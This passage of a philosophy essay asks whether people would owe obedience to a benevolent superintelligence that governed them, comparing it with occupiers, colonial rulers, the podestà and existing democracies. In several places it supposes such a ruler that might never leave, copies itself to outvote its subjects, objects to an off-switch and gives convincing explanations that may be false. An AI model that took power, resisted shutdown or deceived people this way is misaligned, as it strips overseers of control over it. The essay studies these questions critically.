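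A Philippine case, *G.R. No. 409* (1947), supports this separation. The court reasoned that laws on the mutual duties of government and citizens are suspended during an occupation, because they concern only the ousted government. On this view, an occupier takes over the work of governing but not the government's relationship with its citizens.

A community's own law can keep working under an occupier. Chehtman (2013) recounts in *Occupation Courts, Jus ad Bellum, and Non-State Actors* that Belgian courts continued to give judgment in the name of their king during the German occupation in the First World War. The jurist Lassa Oppenheim thought German martial law was what legally bound them. But if two neighbours in Brussels had gone to court over a garden wall, a Belgian judge would have decided the case by Belgian law, and the loser would seem to have owed it to the winner to comply, much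 as before the war. If a German officer had ordered one of them to hand over a horse, it would be much harder to say that this neighbour owed it to the other to obey.

Chehtman argues that occupiers should have the right to punish ordinary crimes, whether or not they are fighting a just war. He limits this right to enforcing existing laws that meet basic human rights standards, and holds that such rights must rest on sufficiently weighty interests. People's interest in having criminal law enforced does not depend on whether they have a duty to obey the enforcer. If he is right, a superintelligence might be entitled to punish thieves in the valley even though nobody there owed it obedience.

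In practice it is hard for an occupier to leave the law unchanged. It may legislate for its own security and for the population's benefit, and Chehtman notes that this power becomes more important the longer an occupation lasts. It can also remove judges and replace them with its own officers. Arai-Takahashi (2012) observes in *Preoccupied with occupation* that many occupiers and scholars have tried to justify exceptions to the general ban on changing an occupied country's laws. A superintelligence that promised to keep the valley's law unless absolutely prevented would probably find reasons to change it too, and its reasons might be better than those occupiers have given.

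The law of occupation is also an imperfect guide to what outsiders may do. Burra (2026) argues in *The adoption of the 1949 Geneva Conventions* that this law developed in a deeply hierarchical legal order, and that a divide between the European and non-European worlds shaped key features of the Conventions.

### Benign colonial rule

Many colonisers claimed to govern for the good of the colonised. In the sixteenth century the Spanish theologian Francisco de Vitoria reported an argument that Spain's princes might take over the government of American Indians if this "could be proved to be in their interest". Three centuries later John Stuart Mill thought that "barbarous" nations would probably benefit from conquest by foreigners. Both arguments relied on contempt for the abilities of the people to be ruled. An argument for rule by a superintelligence has the same form, but it need not rely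 on such contempt, because everyone would be less capable than the ruler.

In *What's Wrong with Colonialism* (2013), Lea Ypi argues that when separate groups form a political association, they must do so on equal and reciprocal terms. This applies both to how the rules are made and to what they require. Most colonial powers failed on both counts, but Ypi thinks colonial rule is wrong even when its rules are good, because they are imposed. Her argument does not depend on nationalism or on who owned the land.

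She compares colonialism to forced marriage. Suppose your parents force you to marry someone who drinks and rules the household harshly. They come to regret it, so they end the marriage and force you to marry someone richer, more handsome and more sophisticated. The new husband may well be better, but you still had no say in whom you married or how you would live together.

The same could be true of a superintelligence that took over from bad human officials. On Ypi's argument, the households would have a complaint even if they were much better off. But she accepts that better rules might outweigh the wrong of imposing them, so it does not follow that the old officials should come back.

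Ypi explains why colonialism is wrong and does not set out when colonised people must obey. But she says that people commit no injustice by resisting an association that others try to force on them, even if they were morally wrong to refuse a fair offer. If resisting does the coloniser no injustice, colonised people can hardly owe it obedience. They may still owe each other a good deal, as villagers who share a well do under any government.

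People do not choose the state they are born into either. Ypi replies that citizens are usually equally able to change the laws, as well as equally subject to them. She compares them to children, who have no say in joining their family but will one day take responsibility for the household. The subjects of a permanent superintelligence would never take on that responsibility.

She also thinks an association can stop being wrongful if its rules come to follow the will of the people it wronged and the effects of the original imposition disappear. Guadeloupe and Martinique are still part of France, but their residents are now full citizens with representatives in parliament, so she thinks no injustice is still taking place there. This fits the Japanese case, where people also gained control over a law that outsiders had imposed.

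According to *The Colonized and the Wrong of Colonialism* (2018), Laura Valentini objects that Ypi leaves it unclear whether the colonisers deny equal terms to individuals or to the group those individuals form. The difference could matter in the valley. Suppose the ruler merged it with a neighbouring valley of 9,000 households and let all 10,000 vote on the levy. Each household would have an equal vote, but the neighbours could outvote the valley nine to one on everything. Ypi requires the consent of those who are offered an association, so she could still object to the merger. Dworkin's theory also raises a doubt about the merger, because the joint law would not express the valley's principles until the two populations shared some.

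Ypi defines colonialism as the subjection of one people to another, and a superintelligence is not a people. But she groups colonialism with apartheid and the oppression of minorities in a wider family of wrongs, in which an association denies its members equality and reciprocity in making decisions. Rule by a superintelligence does not fit easily into that family, because no group of people has a say that the others lack. The households' complaint therefore seems weaker than that of colonised people, though the households have still lost control over their own rules.

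### Outsiders who govern by invitation

From the late twelfth century, many Italian cities hired an outsider, called a podestà, to govern them. He usually came from another city and served for a year or less. Cities valued him partly because he belonged to none of the feuding local families. He swore to uphold the city's statutes, and at the end of his term he faced an inquiry into his conduct. Citizens who obeyed him were following an arrangement their own city had made, under laws that were largely its own.

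The podestà shows that a community's law can remain its own even when the ruler is not a member. If the households hired a superintelligence for a year at a time to apply their own statutes, their position would be much like that of a city governed by a podestà. But at the end of the year, an inquiry into its conduct would be of little use if nobody could follow its reasoning, and the households might have no way to remove it if it refused to leave.

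An invitation also counts for little if people do not understand what they are agreeing to. In Ypi's account of the 1840 Treaty of Waitangi, the English text had Maori chiefs cede "all the rights and powers of Sovereignty" to Queen Victoria, while in the Maori text they gave up only "the government over their land" and kept the unqualified exercise of their chieftainship. A superintelligence could draft terms much harder to understand than these, but it could also choose to explain them better than any colonial official.

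In other cases an international body supplies the mandate. In August 1999, 78.5% of East Timor's voters rejected autonomy within Indonesia, which opened the way to independence. Militias backed by the Indonesian army then devastated much of the territory. That October, Security Council Resolution 1272 gave a United Nations administration all legislative and executive authority there. The administration provisionally kept the existing law, except where it conflicted with human rights standards. East Timor became independent in May 2002.

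The law distinguishes international administration from military rule. According to the Crimes of War Project (2003), an occupation formally ends when a legitimate government, or an international administration that can properly govern the territory, takes over. But international approval alone cannot make the law express a community's principles. The Timorese had voted for independence, which the United Nations administration was there to prepare, but not for the administration itself. They plausibly owed it to each other to obey its rules while they built a state. The case for such a duty would have been much weaker if the United Nations had stayed for 50 years.

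### A ruler with no people of its own

An occupying army serves another country, usually one at war with the inhabitants' own, so inhabitants who swore allegiance to it would be changing sides. The households in the valley may have no other government to be loyal to. A benevolent superintelligence has no other people to enrich at their expense, and if the old government handed over its powers willingly, nobody is waiting to take them back. Conflicting loyalties and exploitation explain much of what is wrong with occupation and colonial rule, but they would not prevent these households from having a duty to obey.

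This is true only if nobody else controls the ruler. Ypi describes how the British East India Company began as an association of just over 100 merchants and became a means for the British Crown to control India indirectly. A superintelligence that took instructions from the company or government that built it would be more like the East India Company than the podestà, however well it governed.

The comparison with colonialism still holds on one point. The households have no share in making their laws, even though nobody profits from leaving them out.

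People in the valley could be worse off in one respect than people under occupation. Occupiers are supposed to leave, and their duty to respect existing law helps the inhabitants keep their own laws until then. The Belgian courts could give judgment in the name of a king who was still alive and who returned to Brussels in 1918. A superintelligence might never leave. Judges in the valley could keep giving judgment in the name of the old council, but after a few generations nobody would remember what the council had stood for.

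## Whether the ruler could be a participant or a member

A ruler could also be a participant in the scheme it manages. In case 3, the superintelligence has interests of its own and gives up computing power it wanted for another purpose, so it looks less like the scheme's manager and more like a party to it. The households might then owe it something for the same reason they owe each other.

To be a participant in a fair-play scheme, the ruler would have to follow the same rules as everyone else and bear burdens that set back its own interests. Without such burdens, it would have no grounds for complaint when a household did not do its share. To be a member of the community, the ruler would have to be in a relationship with the households in which they showed concern for each other, owed each other duties, and neither was the other's inferior.

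A person can be a participant or a member without being both. A labourer from outside the valley who works 8 days on the embankment in return for a dry place to sleep is a participant, and an absentee cheats him too, even if nobody in the valley considers him a member. A newborn baby is a member from birth, though it has done no work and follows no rules. The ruler might likewise qualify for only one role.

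### Whether a machine has anything to lose

Finley argues that artificial agents such as states and corporations can owe duties of fair play. Finley uses an undemanding account of agency from the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, on which an agent has some picture of its surroundings, has goals, and can act to make its surroundings fit its goals. A simple robot can do this. To owe anything, an agent must also be able to recognise and act on moral reasons, and there must be some way to say what benefits it, but it does not need feelings.

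Finley's main example is Italy's navy. In 2013, a boat carrying migrants and refugees sank off Lampedusa, killing more than 300 people, and Italy then began sending out patrols to rescue boats in distress. Finley also assumes that the patrols gave other European Union states better control of their borders, and concludes that those states would owe Italy a share of the cost. This argument doesn't depend on what Italy feels, because Finley thinks that a state, like a sword, does well if it does what people made it for. When people retire a sword from battle and use it to confer knighthoods, it needs to be elegant instead of sharp.

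But Finley holds that this kind of well-being has no moral weight of its own. Suppose that volunteers and donors ran the navy without giving up anything they minded losing, and that no individual gained from the patrols. Other states would be free riding on Italy, and the patrols might strain the navy badly, but on Finley's view nobody would have a moral reason to make those states contribute.

This weakens the ruler's claim in case 3. If the ruler is like the navy, the 8 days' work that each household would owe it under Finley's way of sharing costs matters only if the loss also falls on someone who matters, such as patients waiting for a drug that the ruler would have designed. The ruler could then owe the households a share of the work, because it can act on moral reasons, though they might owe it nothing of moral importance.

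Finley thinks an artefact's well-being has only instrumental value because people give artefacts their purposes from outside. This is a weak reason when the artefact has a mind. Finley rightly says that we cannot deny a state's agency just because it can be explained in terms of other agents, since that would confuse where something came from with what it is. The same reply works here. If a couple had a child only so that somebody would run the farm, the child's interests would not be limited to farming.

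A more common view is that a machine's losses matter only if it is sentient, meaning it can have experiences that feel good or bad. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) reject this view in *Artificial Persons*. They start from Rawls's later work, in which a person, for political purposes, is someone with two capacities. One is a sense of justice, the ability to understand fair terms of cooperation and be moved to act on them. The other is the ability to form, revise and pursue a conception of what is worth doing in life. They argue that a system could have both without feeling anything, and would then be a person with claims of its own.

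Howells-Whitaker and Lazar also argue against adding sentience to Rawls's conditions. There is no test for sentience that all reasonable people accept, and it would be insulting to make citizens prove they had it. Someone who feels pleasure and pain only faintly is still everyone else's equal in matters of justice. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar do not think current AI systems are persons. Language models reason well about morality but do not reliably act on their conclusions, and the two expect artificial persons to appear only if somebody deliberately builds them.

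The example of faint feelings shows that people who feel more do not deserve a higher rank. It doesn't show that someone could feel nothing and still have interests that matter, because the person in the example does feel something. Nor does the fact that we think it wrong to ignore a dead woman's will, although she will never mind, because she once cared what happened to her house. It is hard to settle whether a ruler that had never felt anything could lose out by giving up a project, and case 3 avoids the problem only by stipulating that the ruler has interests.

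### A participant that could manage alone

Even if the ruler is a person, it may not need anyone's cooperation. Rawls thought that principles of justice apply when people have roughly similar powers, so that nobody can dominate the rest, and when resources are scarce enough to make cooperation worthwhile but not so scarce that it breaks down. He called these conditions the circumstances of justice. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar point out that they might not hold for an artificial person, even one no cleverer than a human being, because it could copy itself easily, last indefinitely and live on electricity instead of food. They recall Aristotle's remark that a god has no need to live in a city, and wonder whether the same could be true of artificial persons.

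A superintelligence would have even less need of its neighbours. It might therefore not join the scheme, but if it does join, its lack of need does not cancel its claim as ruler. Suppose one household lives on a houseboat and would survive any flood, but does its 8 days because it wants dry lanes and has accepted the rota. An absentee takes advantage of that household just as much as of the others.

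The requirement to submit to the same rules is harder to meet. Hobbes thought that a sovereign could not be subject to its own laws, because it could repeal any law that troubled it. If the ruler promises 8,000 days' worth of computing power this year and can cut the figure to zero tomorrow, it is not bound as the households are. It still bears the burden for as long as it leaves the rule in place. But Tosi's argument for following a scheme's rules was that the others had given up both their time and the freedom to decide how to contribute, and a ruler that sets its own contribution keeps that freedom. It could ask for something in return for its burden, but it would have a much weaker case for demanding that the households contribute on its terms. Its case would improve if an independent court could hold it to its share.

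Suppose there is such a court, and the ruler does half the work, which is a real burden to it. Each household now works 4 days. If one stays at home, and the ruler does half of the missing work while the other 999 households share the rest equally, the ruler works 2 extra days and each of those households works about a minute more. The absentee has cheated the ruler more than it has cheated any neighbour.

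The ruler would still have a fellow worker's claim. The households would owe their share to one more party, but this would not give the ruler a right to command them, any more than doing the most digging gives a villager the right to run the village.

### Whether the ruler should have a vote

If the ruler belonged to the community, it might be entitled to a say in how the community is governed. Democratic theorists call the people with this entitlement the demos, and they disagree about who should be in it. Some would include everyone whose interests a decision affects, and others everyone subject to the law.

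The first view needs some limit on which interests count. A chess program has goals that a new law could frustrate, and a virus is organised to reproduce, but nobody wants to give either of them a vote. One option is to count only the interests of beings that can form and pursue plans for their lives. A ruler with projects of its own would pass this test whether or not it felt anything, but small children would fail it, and their interests surely matter. Another option is to count the interests of every conscious being. This includes children, along with many animals, but leaves out an unfeeling ruler however well it reasons. (Children and animals might still not vote, because using a vote takes abilities that they lack.)

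The second view depends on what it takes to be subject to the law. If legal personality were enough, the test would be easy to pass, because legislators can confer it on almost anything, as New Zealand's did on a river. A stricter test, based on Raz's view that law claims legitimate authority over its subjects, includes only those who can follow the law and judge whether its authority is legitimate. A superintelligence could certainly follow complicated rules, and if it had a sense of justice, it could presumably judge the law's legitimacy too.

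A ruler is an odd candidate for inclusion on this second view, because it makes the law. It has a claim to a vote only if it is subject to its own laws, and then its claim is the same as any other subject's. The argument for including it therefore does not support letting it rule alone.

It would also be hard to know how many votes the ruler should have. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar note that "one person, one vote" assumes that we can count persons, but an artificial person might split into copies and merge again. If each household and each copy had one vote, a ruler that made 1,001 copies of itself on the morning of an election could outvote the whole valley. Giving the copies a single vote between them would prevent this, but would seem unfair if they had lived apart for 20 years and disagreed about nearly everything.

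One possibility they raise is that humans and artificial persons might live as two separate groups, under something like the law that governs relations between peoples. The ruler would then be more like a neighbouring country than a fellow citizen. The households could have substantial duties to it, such as keeping agreements and leaving its property alone, but people do not normally have to obey a neighbouring country's laws.

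### Concern and commitment

Dworkin judges equal concern by a group's practices rather than its members' feelings, so a ruler without feelings could do its part to meet his conditions. The households would also have to show concern for the ruler. They might keep its machines dry, avoid wasting its computing power, and listen when it said that a law was damaging its projects. If they did none of this, the ruler would be more like a generous patron than a member.

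The ruler could be treated differently from a human being and still receive equal concern. Suppose a flood threatens a family and one of the ruler's machines, and the only boat can save just one of them. If the ruler has a recent copy of everything on the machine, it would lose an afternoon's work, while the family could die. Saving the family would be consistent with equal concern for the ruler. The case would be much harder if the machine held the only copy of a person.

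Membership is easier to establish on Margaret Gilbert's theory, because it requires neither equal concern nor equal power. The theory relies on joint commitment, in which people commit themselves to doing something as a body. If two people are walking together and one turns off without a word, the other can object, even though neither promised anything and nobody was harmed. According to a review of her book *A Theory of Political Obligation* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Gilbert thinks membership of a political society works in the same way. She holds that being a member just is having an obligation to the other members to uphold the society's political institutions.

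If the households made a joint commitment to accept the ruler's decisions without including the ruler as a party, they would owe this to each other. If the ruler were also a party, it would owe them something too. Gilbert holds that no party can normally end a joint commitment alone, so the ruler could not withdraw whenever it liked, and the households could rebuke it if it tried.

Philosophers disagree about whether a machine could be a party. Löhr (2022), in *Robot rights in joint action*, argues that when people work together with robots, there is reason to ascribe to the robots entitlements against their partners, even if the robots feel nothing. Miller argues that robots that are not moral agents cannot have the rights and duties of an institutional role, since institutional duties usually depend on moral ones. This is a good objection to giving an office to today's machines, but it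 would not apply to an artificial person with a sense of justice. Another difficulty is that a joint commitment involves the idea of a group. Salice and Michael (2017), in *Joint commitments and group identification*, discuss what it would take for people to identify as a group with robots. The households might find it much easier to think of themselves as a group with a machine that worked beside them than with one that fined them.

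Even if the households and the ruler had a joint commitment, Gilbert's theory also would not by itself show that the households morally ought to obey. She does not derive the obligations of joint commitment from general moral principles, and she allows that people can have these obligations even when the commitment is to something bad, such as a burglary.

### The pets of a kind owner

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, denies that people could be the equals of a superintelligence, however kind it was. The paper opens with a 1970 remark by Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, about what computers might do once in control: "If we’re lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets". Sparrow replies that pets with kind owners are still pets.

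The argument uses Pettit's republican theory of freedom. On this theory, one party dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, meaning that nothing forces it to consider the other's interests. Domination does not require actual interference. A dog whose owner never shuts a door can go anywhere in the house, but only because the owner allows it. Pettit suggests testing for domination by asking whether people can look each other in the eye without fear or flattery. Sparrow thinks people would fail this test with a superintelligence, since they would know that they survived only because it let them.

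Sparrow argues that even a benevolent ruler that interfered only in people's interests would leave them unfree. People are free only if they can contest a government's decisions and, in the end, remove it, and they could not do this to a superintelligence able to outwit them. The ruler would have to be incapable of wanting to harm anyone, because one that simply had no wish to could change its mind. Sparrow doubts that anyone could impose such a limit, and adds that a ruler with a fixed idea of people's interests might be stuck with a mistaken one.

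Domination comes in degrees, and a superintelligent ruler's power would be near the top of the scale. One might object that this account makes domination too common, since 999 households in the valley could always gang up on the remaining one and nothing physically stops them. But they would have to agree among themselves, and any of them could refuse or warn the victim, whereas a superintelligence would not need anyone's agreement.

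The households would be safer if they had a working switch that could turn the ruler off. The households and the ruler would then have power over each other. But if the ruler is a person, its existence would depend on their goodwill, and it might have the same complaint against them that Sparrow makes on our behalf. Sparrow says there is a deep tension between an AI system's freedom and ours. Dividing control of the switch among many people, who could use it only for stated reasons, might reduce this tension, much as a constitution limits what a majority can do to one citizen.

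Sparrow's argument does not by itself exclude the ruler from the kind of community Dworkin described in 1986, which could have ranks, as an army does. Dworkin's 2011 argument is stricter because it requires vulnerability to be mutual, and it would not be mutual without something like the switch.

Unequal power matters much less to fair play. If a king took his turn at clearing the ditch, a villager who slipped away would cheat him as well as the others, whatever else was wrong with the king's position.

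### Whether people repay machines

Experiments can show whether people behave as if they owed machines anything. In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) ran nine experiments using five economic games. People played for real money and knew whether their partner was another person or an AI system. In the Trust game, the first player can end the game with 30 points for each player, or let the second player choose. The second player can then give each player 70 points, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. A second player who gets to choose knows that the first player has taken a risk.

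In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players choose at the same time. They do better if both cooperate than if neither does, but each can gain by not cooperating when the other does. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) repeated these two games with 600 people in Japan and compared them with 604 people in the United States from the earlier study. The table gives the percentage who cooperated.

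| Game | Country | With a human partner | With an AI partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (second player) | United States | 75% | 34% |
| Trust (second player) | Japan | 66% | 56% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | United States | 49% | 36% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Japan | 41% | 42% |

The Americans took advantage of the machine mainly when they gained from it. Distrust does not explain why they cooperated less, since 83% of second players in the Trust game had expected an AI partner to cooperate, compared with 79% for a human one. Simply wanting to beat the machine does not explain it either. In the Stag Hunt, where people lose points by letting down a cooperative partner, 80% of those with an AI partner cooperated and 86% of those with a human one, a difference that could easily be chance in a game with 205 players. In the Trust game, people still took advantage of the machine when the researchers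 told them that it was earning money for an institution.

Karpus and colleagues also had 326 people play a game they designed, in which one player can do the other a favour but gains nothing by it. Of those who received the favour from a person, 43% returned it, compared with 22% of those who received it from an AI system. People who exploited the machine also felt less guilty than those who exploited a person. The researchers suggest that we may see a person's cooperation as a sacrifice, chosen over a selfish alternative, and a machine's as merely what somebody programmed it to do. If so, the households in case 3 might feel they owed the ruler nothing even if it was giving up a great deal.

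In Japan, the gap between how players treated human and AI partners was small enough to be due to chance. Japanese players who had exploited an AI partner rated their guilt at 2.5 on average, on a 0-to-6 scale, while Americans rated theirs at 0.7. The study does not prove that people in Japan treat machines and humans alike, because it had only a 23% chance of detecting a gap of the size it observed. It has better evidence, at least in the Trust game, that the gap is smaller in Japan than in the United States. The Japanese players took part in the summer of 2021, before most people had used a chatbot that could hold a conversation, so attitudes in both countries may have changed since.

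More recent work suggests that the setting matters. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), a review, reports that people often cooperate less with partners they know to be artificial, and concludes that responding to what a partner does is separate from feeling obliged to repay it. But *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) found that the group's behaviour, not the labels on the partners, predicted cooperation when people got only anonymous, combined feedback about their group. The embankment is somewhat similar, because a household that sees a finished stretch of wall may not know whether neighbours or machines built it.

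None of these results shows what people owe. If feeling obliged created an obligation, the same machine could be owed fair treatment in Japan but not in the United States. Many slave owners felt little guilt about living off other people's work, but they were still wrong to do it. People can also feel guilty without having wronged anybody, as when a child apologises to a toy for dropping it. In the comparison of Japan and the United States, the AI system's points were worth nothing to it or to any human being, so an American who took all 100 points may have cheated nobody, just as a Japanese player who shared them may have been kind to nobody.

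People's attitudes matter more to membership than to fair play, because households that saw nothing wrong in cheating the ruler would show it little concern. If they came to treat it as fairly as many of the Japanese players treated their AI partners, it might come closer to being a member. It would still not be a participant in fair play if it had nothing to lose.

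## Whether existing states pass the tests any better

A nonhuman ruler fails many of the conditions for political obligation if it has nothing to lose and its subjects can neither vote it out nor deal with it as equals. According to Simmons, existing states fail them too.

### Simmons's philosophical anarchism

Simmons is a philosophical anarchist, but he doesn't think legitimate government is impossible. Wolff came close to saying it was. He argued that each person's primary obligation is to be autonomous, which means refusing to be ruled. People could then have a duty to obey only in a direct democracy where every citizen had approved every law. Critics reply that autonomy doesn't outweigh everything else, and that Wolff's reasoning would also rule out promises, because they commit people in advance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that even Simmons calls the argument a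 "failed attempt".

Simmons bases his view on the record of actual states and of the arguments for them. He allows that people could owe obedience to an ideally free and just democracy they had all contracted to join, but he holds that no existing state has shown that its subjects generally owe it obedience. Few subjects have freely consented, most receive the state's benefits without accepting them, and in large states they hardly cooperate in the sense he thinks fair play requires.

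Perhaps the theories could succeed together. Suppose 10% of the valley's households had sworn to obey the old human government, 25% had accepted its benefits in Simmons's full sense, and 40% belonged to the community in a way that bound them. If these groups overlapped only by chance, about 595 of the 1,000 households would have at least one source of obligation and 405 would have none. Simmons thinks that theorists who combine accounts have not shown that the combination covers enough people. He also thinks they offer little more than a list of reasons that sometimes apply. Fives (2023) replies that legitimate authority has several grounds, including distributive justice. If so, a government that divided burdens and benefits fairly might have some claim on the other 405 households, and so might a nonhuman ruler that divided them more fairly.

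Simmons (1999), in *Justification and Legitimacy*, also separates whether it is good that a state exists from what rights it has over a particular person. An insurance company may be efficient, charitable and cheap, but it cannot bill people who never bought a policy. Simmons thinks the same is true of states. Treating people well and giving them benefits they did not ask for does not usually create a right to direct them. So neither a superintelligence nor a human government could earn a right to obedience just by governing well.

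### If both rulers fail

If Simmons is right, the valley's old council had no general right to obedience, and neither does the superintelligence. Anyone who objects that people have no duty to obey a machine would then have to admit that they had no duty to obey the council either.

This parity argument works only for those who accept its premise. Klosko, Dagger and Horton all think that people can owe obedience to states much like existing ones, so on their views the ruler's failures could still distinguish it from those states. The argument also doesn't show that the superintelligence is as good a ruler as the council, because both could fail the same tests even if one had much more serious faults.

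The table compares a typical democracy with a benevolent superintelligence.

| Condition | Typical democracy | Nonhuman ruler |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal sacrifice | Officials and citizens pay the same taxes, though many comply from habit or fear | Subjects may share burdens with each other, but the ruler shares them only if it has interests of its own |
| A say in the terms | Each citizen has one vote among millions | Subjects have a say only if the ruler gives them one |
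| Mutual concern | Laws show it unevenly | Subjects can show it to each other, but may have fewer occasions to |
| Equal standing | Wealth and office give some people more power, but officials return to private life | Subjects may be each other's equals, but not the ruler's |
| Possibility of reform | Citizens can replace the government and change the constitution | Subjects may need the ruler's permission |

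Reciprocal sacrifice and mutual concern do not separate the two rulers very sharply, because subjects can provide both among themselves. Voting separates them more. One citizen among 50 million voters has almost no chance of deciding an election, but 26 million of them can remove a government by voting together, which the same number of people without votes cannot do.

Existing states and a superintelligence differ more over reform. Swiss women could not vote in federal elections until 1971, when about two-thirds of the men who voted approved the change. About two-thirds had rejected it in 1959. The women needed permission from the people with power, as the households would under a superintelligence. But those men were the women's husbands, brothers and colleagues and depended on them, whereas a superintelligence might not need anything from its subjects.

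Rost adds that one check on a human institution can fail while others still work. A central bank may explain itself badly, but legislators can still question its governors and replace them. With a superintelligence, the gap in capability alone might leave people unable to follow its explanations, judge its answers or impose a penalty. The Roman Republic could give a dictator full authority in an emergency, but for no more than six months. Cincinnatus, the traditional example, took the office in 458 BC, dealt with the military crisis in 16 days and resigned. Rost thinks the arrangement worked partly because the dictator belonged to a community that expected him to give up power and could make him regret keeping it.

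The prospect of reform, however, does not give people a duty to obey in the meantime. It would be strange to say that Swiss women in 1960 owed their state obedience because it would let them vote in 1971. The parity argument still holds as a claim about what people owe now, but the difference in prospects for reform is a strong reason not to put a superintelligence in charge.

A superintelligence could make membership more voluntary than existing states do. Simmons suggests that societies could do this by offering several classes of citizenship, including a status for residents who are not citizens, and by helping people to emigrate and resettle. A very capable ruler could provide these options more easily than most governments. Suppose 700 of the valley's households freely chose full membership and 300 chose to live there without it. Simmons holds that a state can be legitimate with respect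 to some subjects and not others, so the ruler could have authority over the 700 if their choice was well informed and the arrangement was otherwise acceptable. He doubts that existing states have authority over so many of their subjects.

### Decisions that nobody can follow

Critics of government by algorithm often object that people cannot understand its decisions. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), John Danaher argues that this threatens its legitimacy. He uses "algocracy" to mean a system in which computer algorithms organise the information behind public decisions and so limit what people can do. He expressly sets aside the possibility of AI seizing control of government, but his argument clearly bears on it.

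Danaher models the argument on David Estlund's work on rule by experts. Legitimate procedures must allow people to take part in public decisions and to understand them. Growing reliance on algorithms limits both, so it threatens legitimacy. Danaher thinks results matter too, but that judging procedures only by results might justify treating witnesses cruelly if this made verdicts more accurate.

One of Danaher's examples is an Amazon warehouse in which an algorithm puts each item wherever there is shelf space. The purpose is easy to grasp and the system is efficient, but workers cannot find anything without the algorithm. Danaher fears that public decisions will become similarly hard to follow. If a program picks out likely tax evaders, he thinks citizens must be able to examine the factors it uses, and not just know what it does, to count as moral equals. They need not be able to examine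 every detail of how it works.

Danaher does not conclude that governments should stop using algorithms. Algorithms can help an understaffed tax agency find evasion, and they might avoid some of the biases of human officials, though they can also reproduce those biases. In *Legitimacy and automated decisions*, Chomanski (2022) also thinks governments have good reasons to rely on algorithmic advice despite the threat to legitimacy.

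Human government can be opaque too. Danaher accepts that experts may be unable to explain their own judgements, and few taxpayers could explain their country's tax code. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will commit further crimes, although its developer kept its workings secret. Rost points out that COMPAS is a simple statistical model, so people could have understood it if the company had disclosed it. The court required warnings about the program's limits and let it inform sentences but not determine them. A judge who distrusted the score could disregard it, but no human judge would be there to do so if a superintelligence decided every case.

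*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) goes further than Danaher and calls opacity itself a defect in legitimacy, because legitimacy depends on whether people can recognise power as rightfully exercised. The force of this argument depends on what counts as recognition. Simmons warns that if a ruler's legitimacy consisted in its subjects' belief in it, the ruler could increase it by indoctrination or mind control. A superintelligence might give every household a completely convincing explanation of the levy, whether or not the explanation was true.

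In *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, Volkov (2025) argues that Danaher's case is too simple. Opacity can undermine legitimacy, but only because governing opaquely leads rulers to breach their obligations and the public's rights. For example, a minister who hides the reasons for a labour levy may breach a duty to answer to the people who must do the work. Algorithmic decision-makers do not seem to be subject to these constraints in the relevant sense, so Volkov thinks the standards for human governments apply to them with less force. Volkov concludes that critics of rule by algorithm need new arguments, but not that such rule is legitimate.

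One answer is that the people who use an algorithm still have duties. *What we owe to decision-subjects* (Grant, Behrends and Basl, 2023) argues that decision-makers owe consideration to the people they decide about, and that using an automated system can violate this duty. A council that let an opaque program set the levy could wrong the households even if the program could not. This answer doesn't help if a superintelligence rules alone, because no council is using it. But if the ruler had a sense of justice and could act on it, as an artificial person could, it would presumably have duties of its own, and Volkov's point would not excuse it from explaining itself.

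### A ruler that owes its subjects nothing

However, if the ruler is not a moral agent and owes its subjects nothing, it is not obvious that they could owe it anything.

People certainly have duties to some beings that have none themselves, such as newborn babies. Henry VI became king of England in 1422, when he was eight months old, and his subjects supposedly owed him allegiance although he was too young to owe them anything. But a council governed on his behalf and took on the duties he could not. A superintelligence that ruled alone would have no such council.

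A baby's needs give it claims on other people, but not a right to give them orders. Similarly, a ruler with interests might have a claim that people not damage it, even if it owed them nothing. Its interests alone would not give it a claim to obedience. On Hart's account, the right to obedience belongs to people who have themselves submitted to the rules, and on Dworkin's, members of a community have duties to each other. So on neither theory would people owe obedience to a ruler that could not have duties.

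Households might still owe it to each other to obey the ruler. In Hobbes's account, subjects covenant with one another to obey the sovereign, which makes no covenant with them and so cannot break one. Households could likewise agree among themselves to obey a machine, or could owe each other compliance because they shared the burdens of its rules. Volkov's point is therefore of limited help to the ruler. If the ruler has no duty to explain itself because it cannot have duties, it also has no claim of its own to obedience under either theory.

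### Reasons to comply anyway

Simmons thinks that people who have no duty to obey should decide case by case how to respond to the state. They would still often have to do what the law requires, because breaking it would endanger or cheat their neighbours. But they could ignore a ban on whistling, unless whistling did some harm.

People who judge for themselves will sometimes be wrong, and a superintelligence would often know better. But Estlund warns against concluding that because someone is an expert, they are also the boss. Suppose the superintelligence orders everyone off the low ground. A household that can see no danger has an excellent reason to leave, but it would have the same reason if a reliable weather forecaster gave the same warning. That reason would disappear if the household learned that the order was a mistake, whereas a duty to obey would remain, although other reasons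 might outweigh it.

Chaim Gans thinks the radicalism of philosophical anarchists is false, while Thomas Senor thinks it is a real threat to political order. Neither charge is decisive, because denying a duty to obey the law changes what people may do about pointless laws, and people have other reasons to obey most of the laws that keep order.

The lack of a duty to obey also doesn't entitle people to resist. Simmons thinks people have moral reasons not to undermine a justified kind of state, even if it has no right to their obedience. He distinguishes refusing to take part from attacking what others have built. Whether or not a household that stays at home is free riding, one that wrecks the ruler's pumps endangers everyone who depends on them. Similarly, a decent human government's lack of a right to obedience would not make it acceptable for a superintelligence to overthrow it.

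Simmons quotes two philosophers who separate the right to enforce laws from the duty to obey them. Robert Ladenson treats the right to rule as a justification for using force, which does not imply a duty to comply. Christopher Wellman holds that an account of legitimacy explains why coercion is permissible, and that political obligation is a separate matter. Simmons objects that a right merely to control people would be like a zookeeper's right to control the animals, and that states claim more than this. He is right about what states claim, but that does not show they are entitled to it. A superintelligence might have only the zookeeper's right, which would humiliate its subjects but might be enough to keep the peace.

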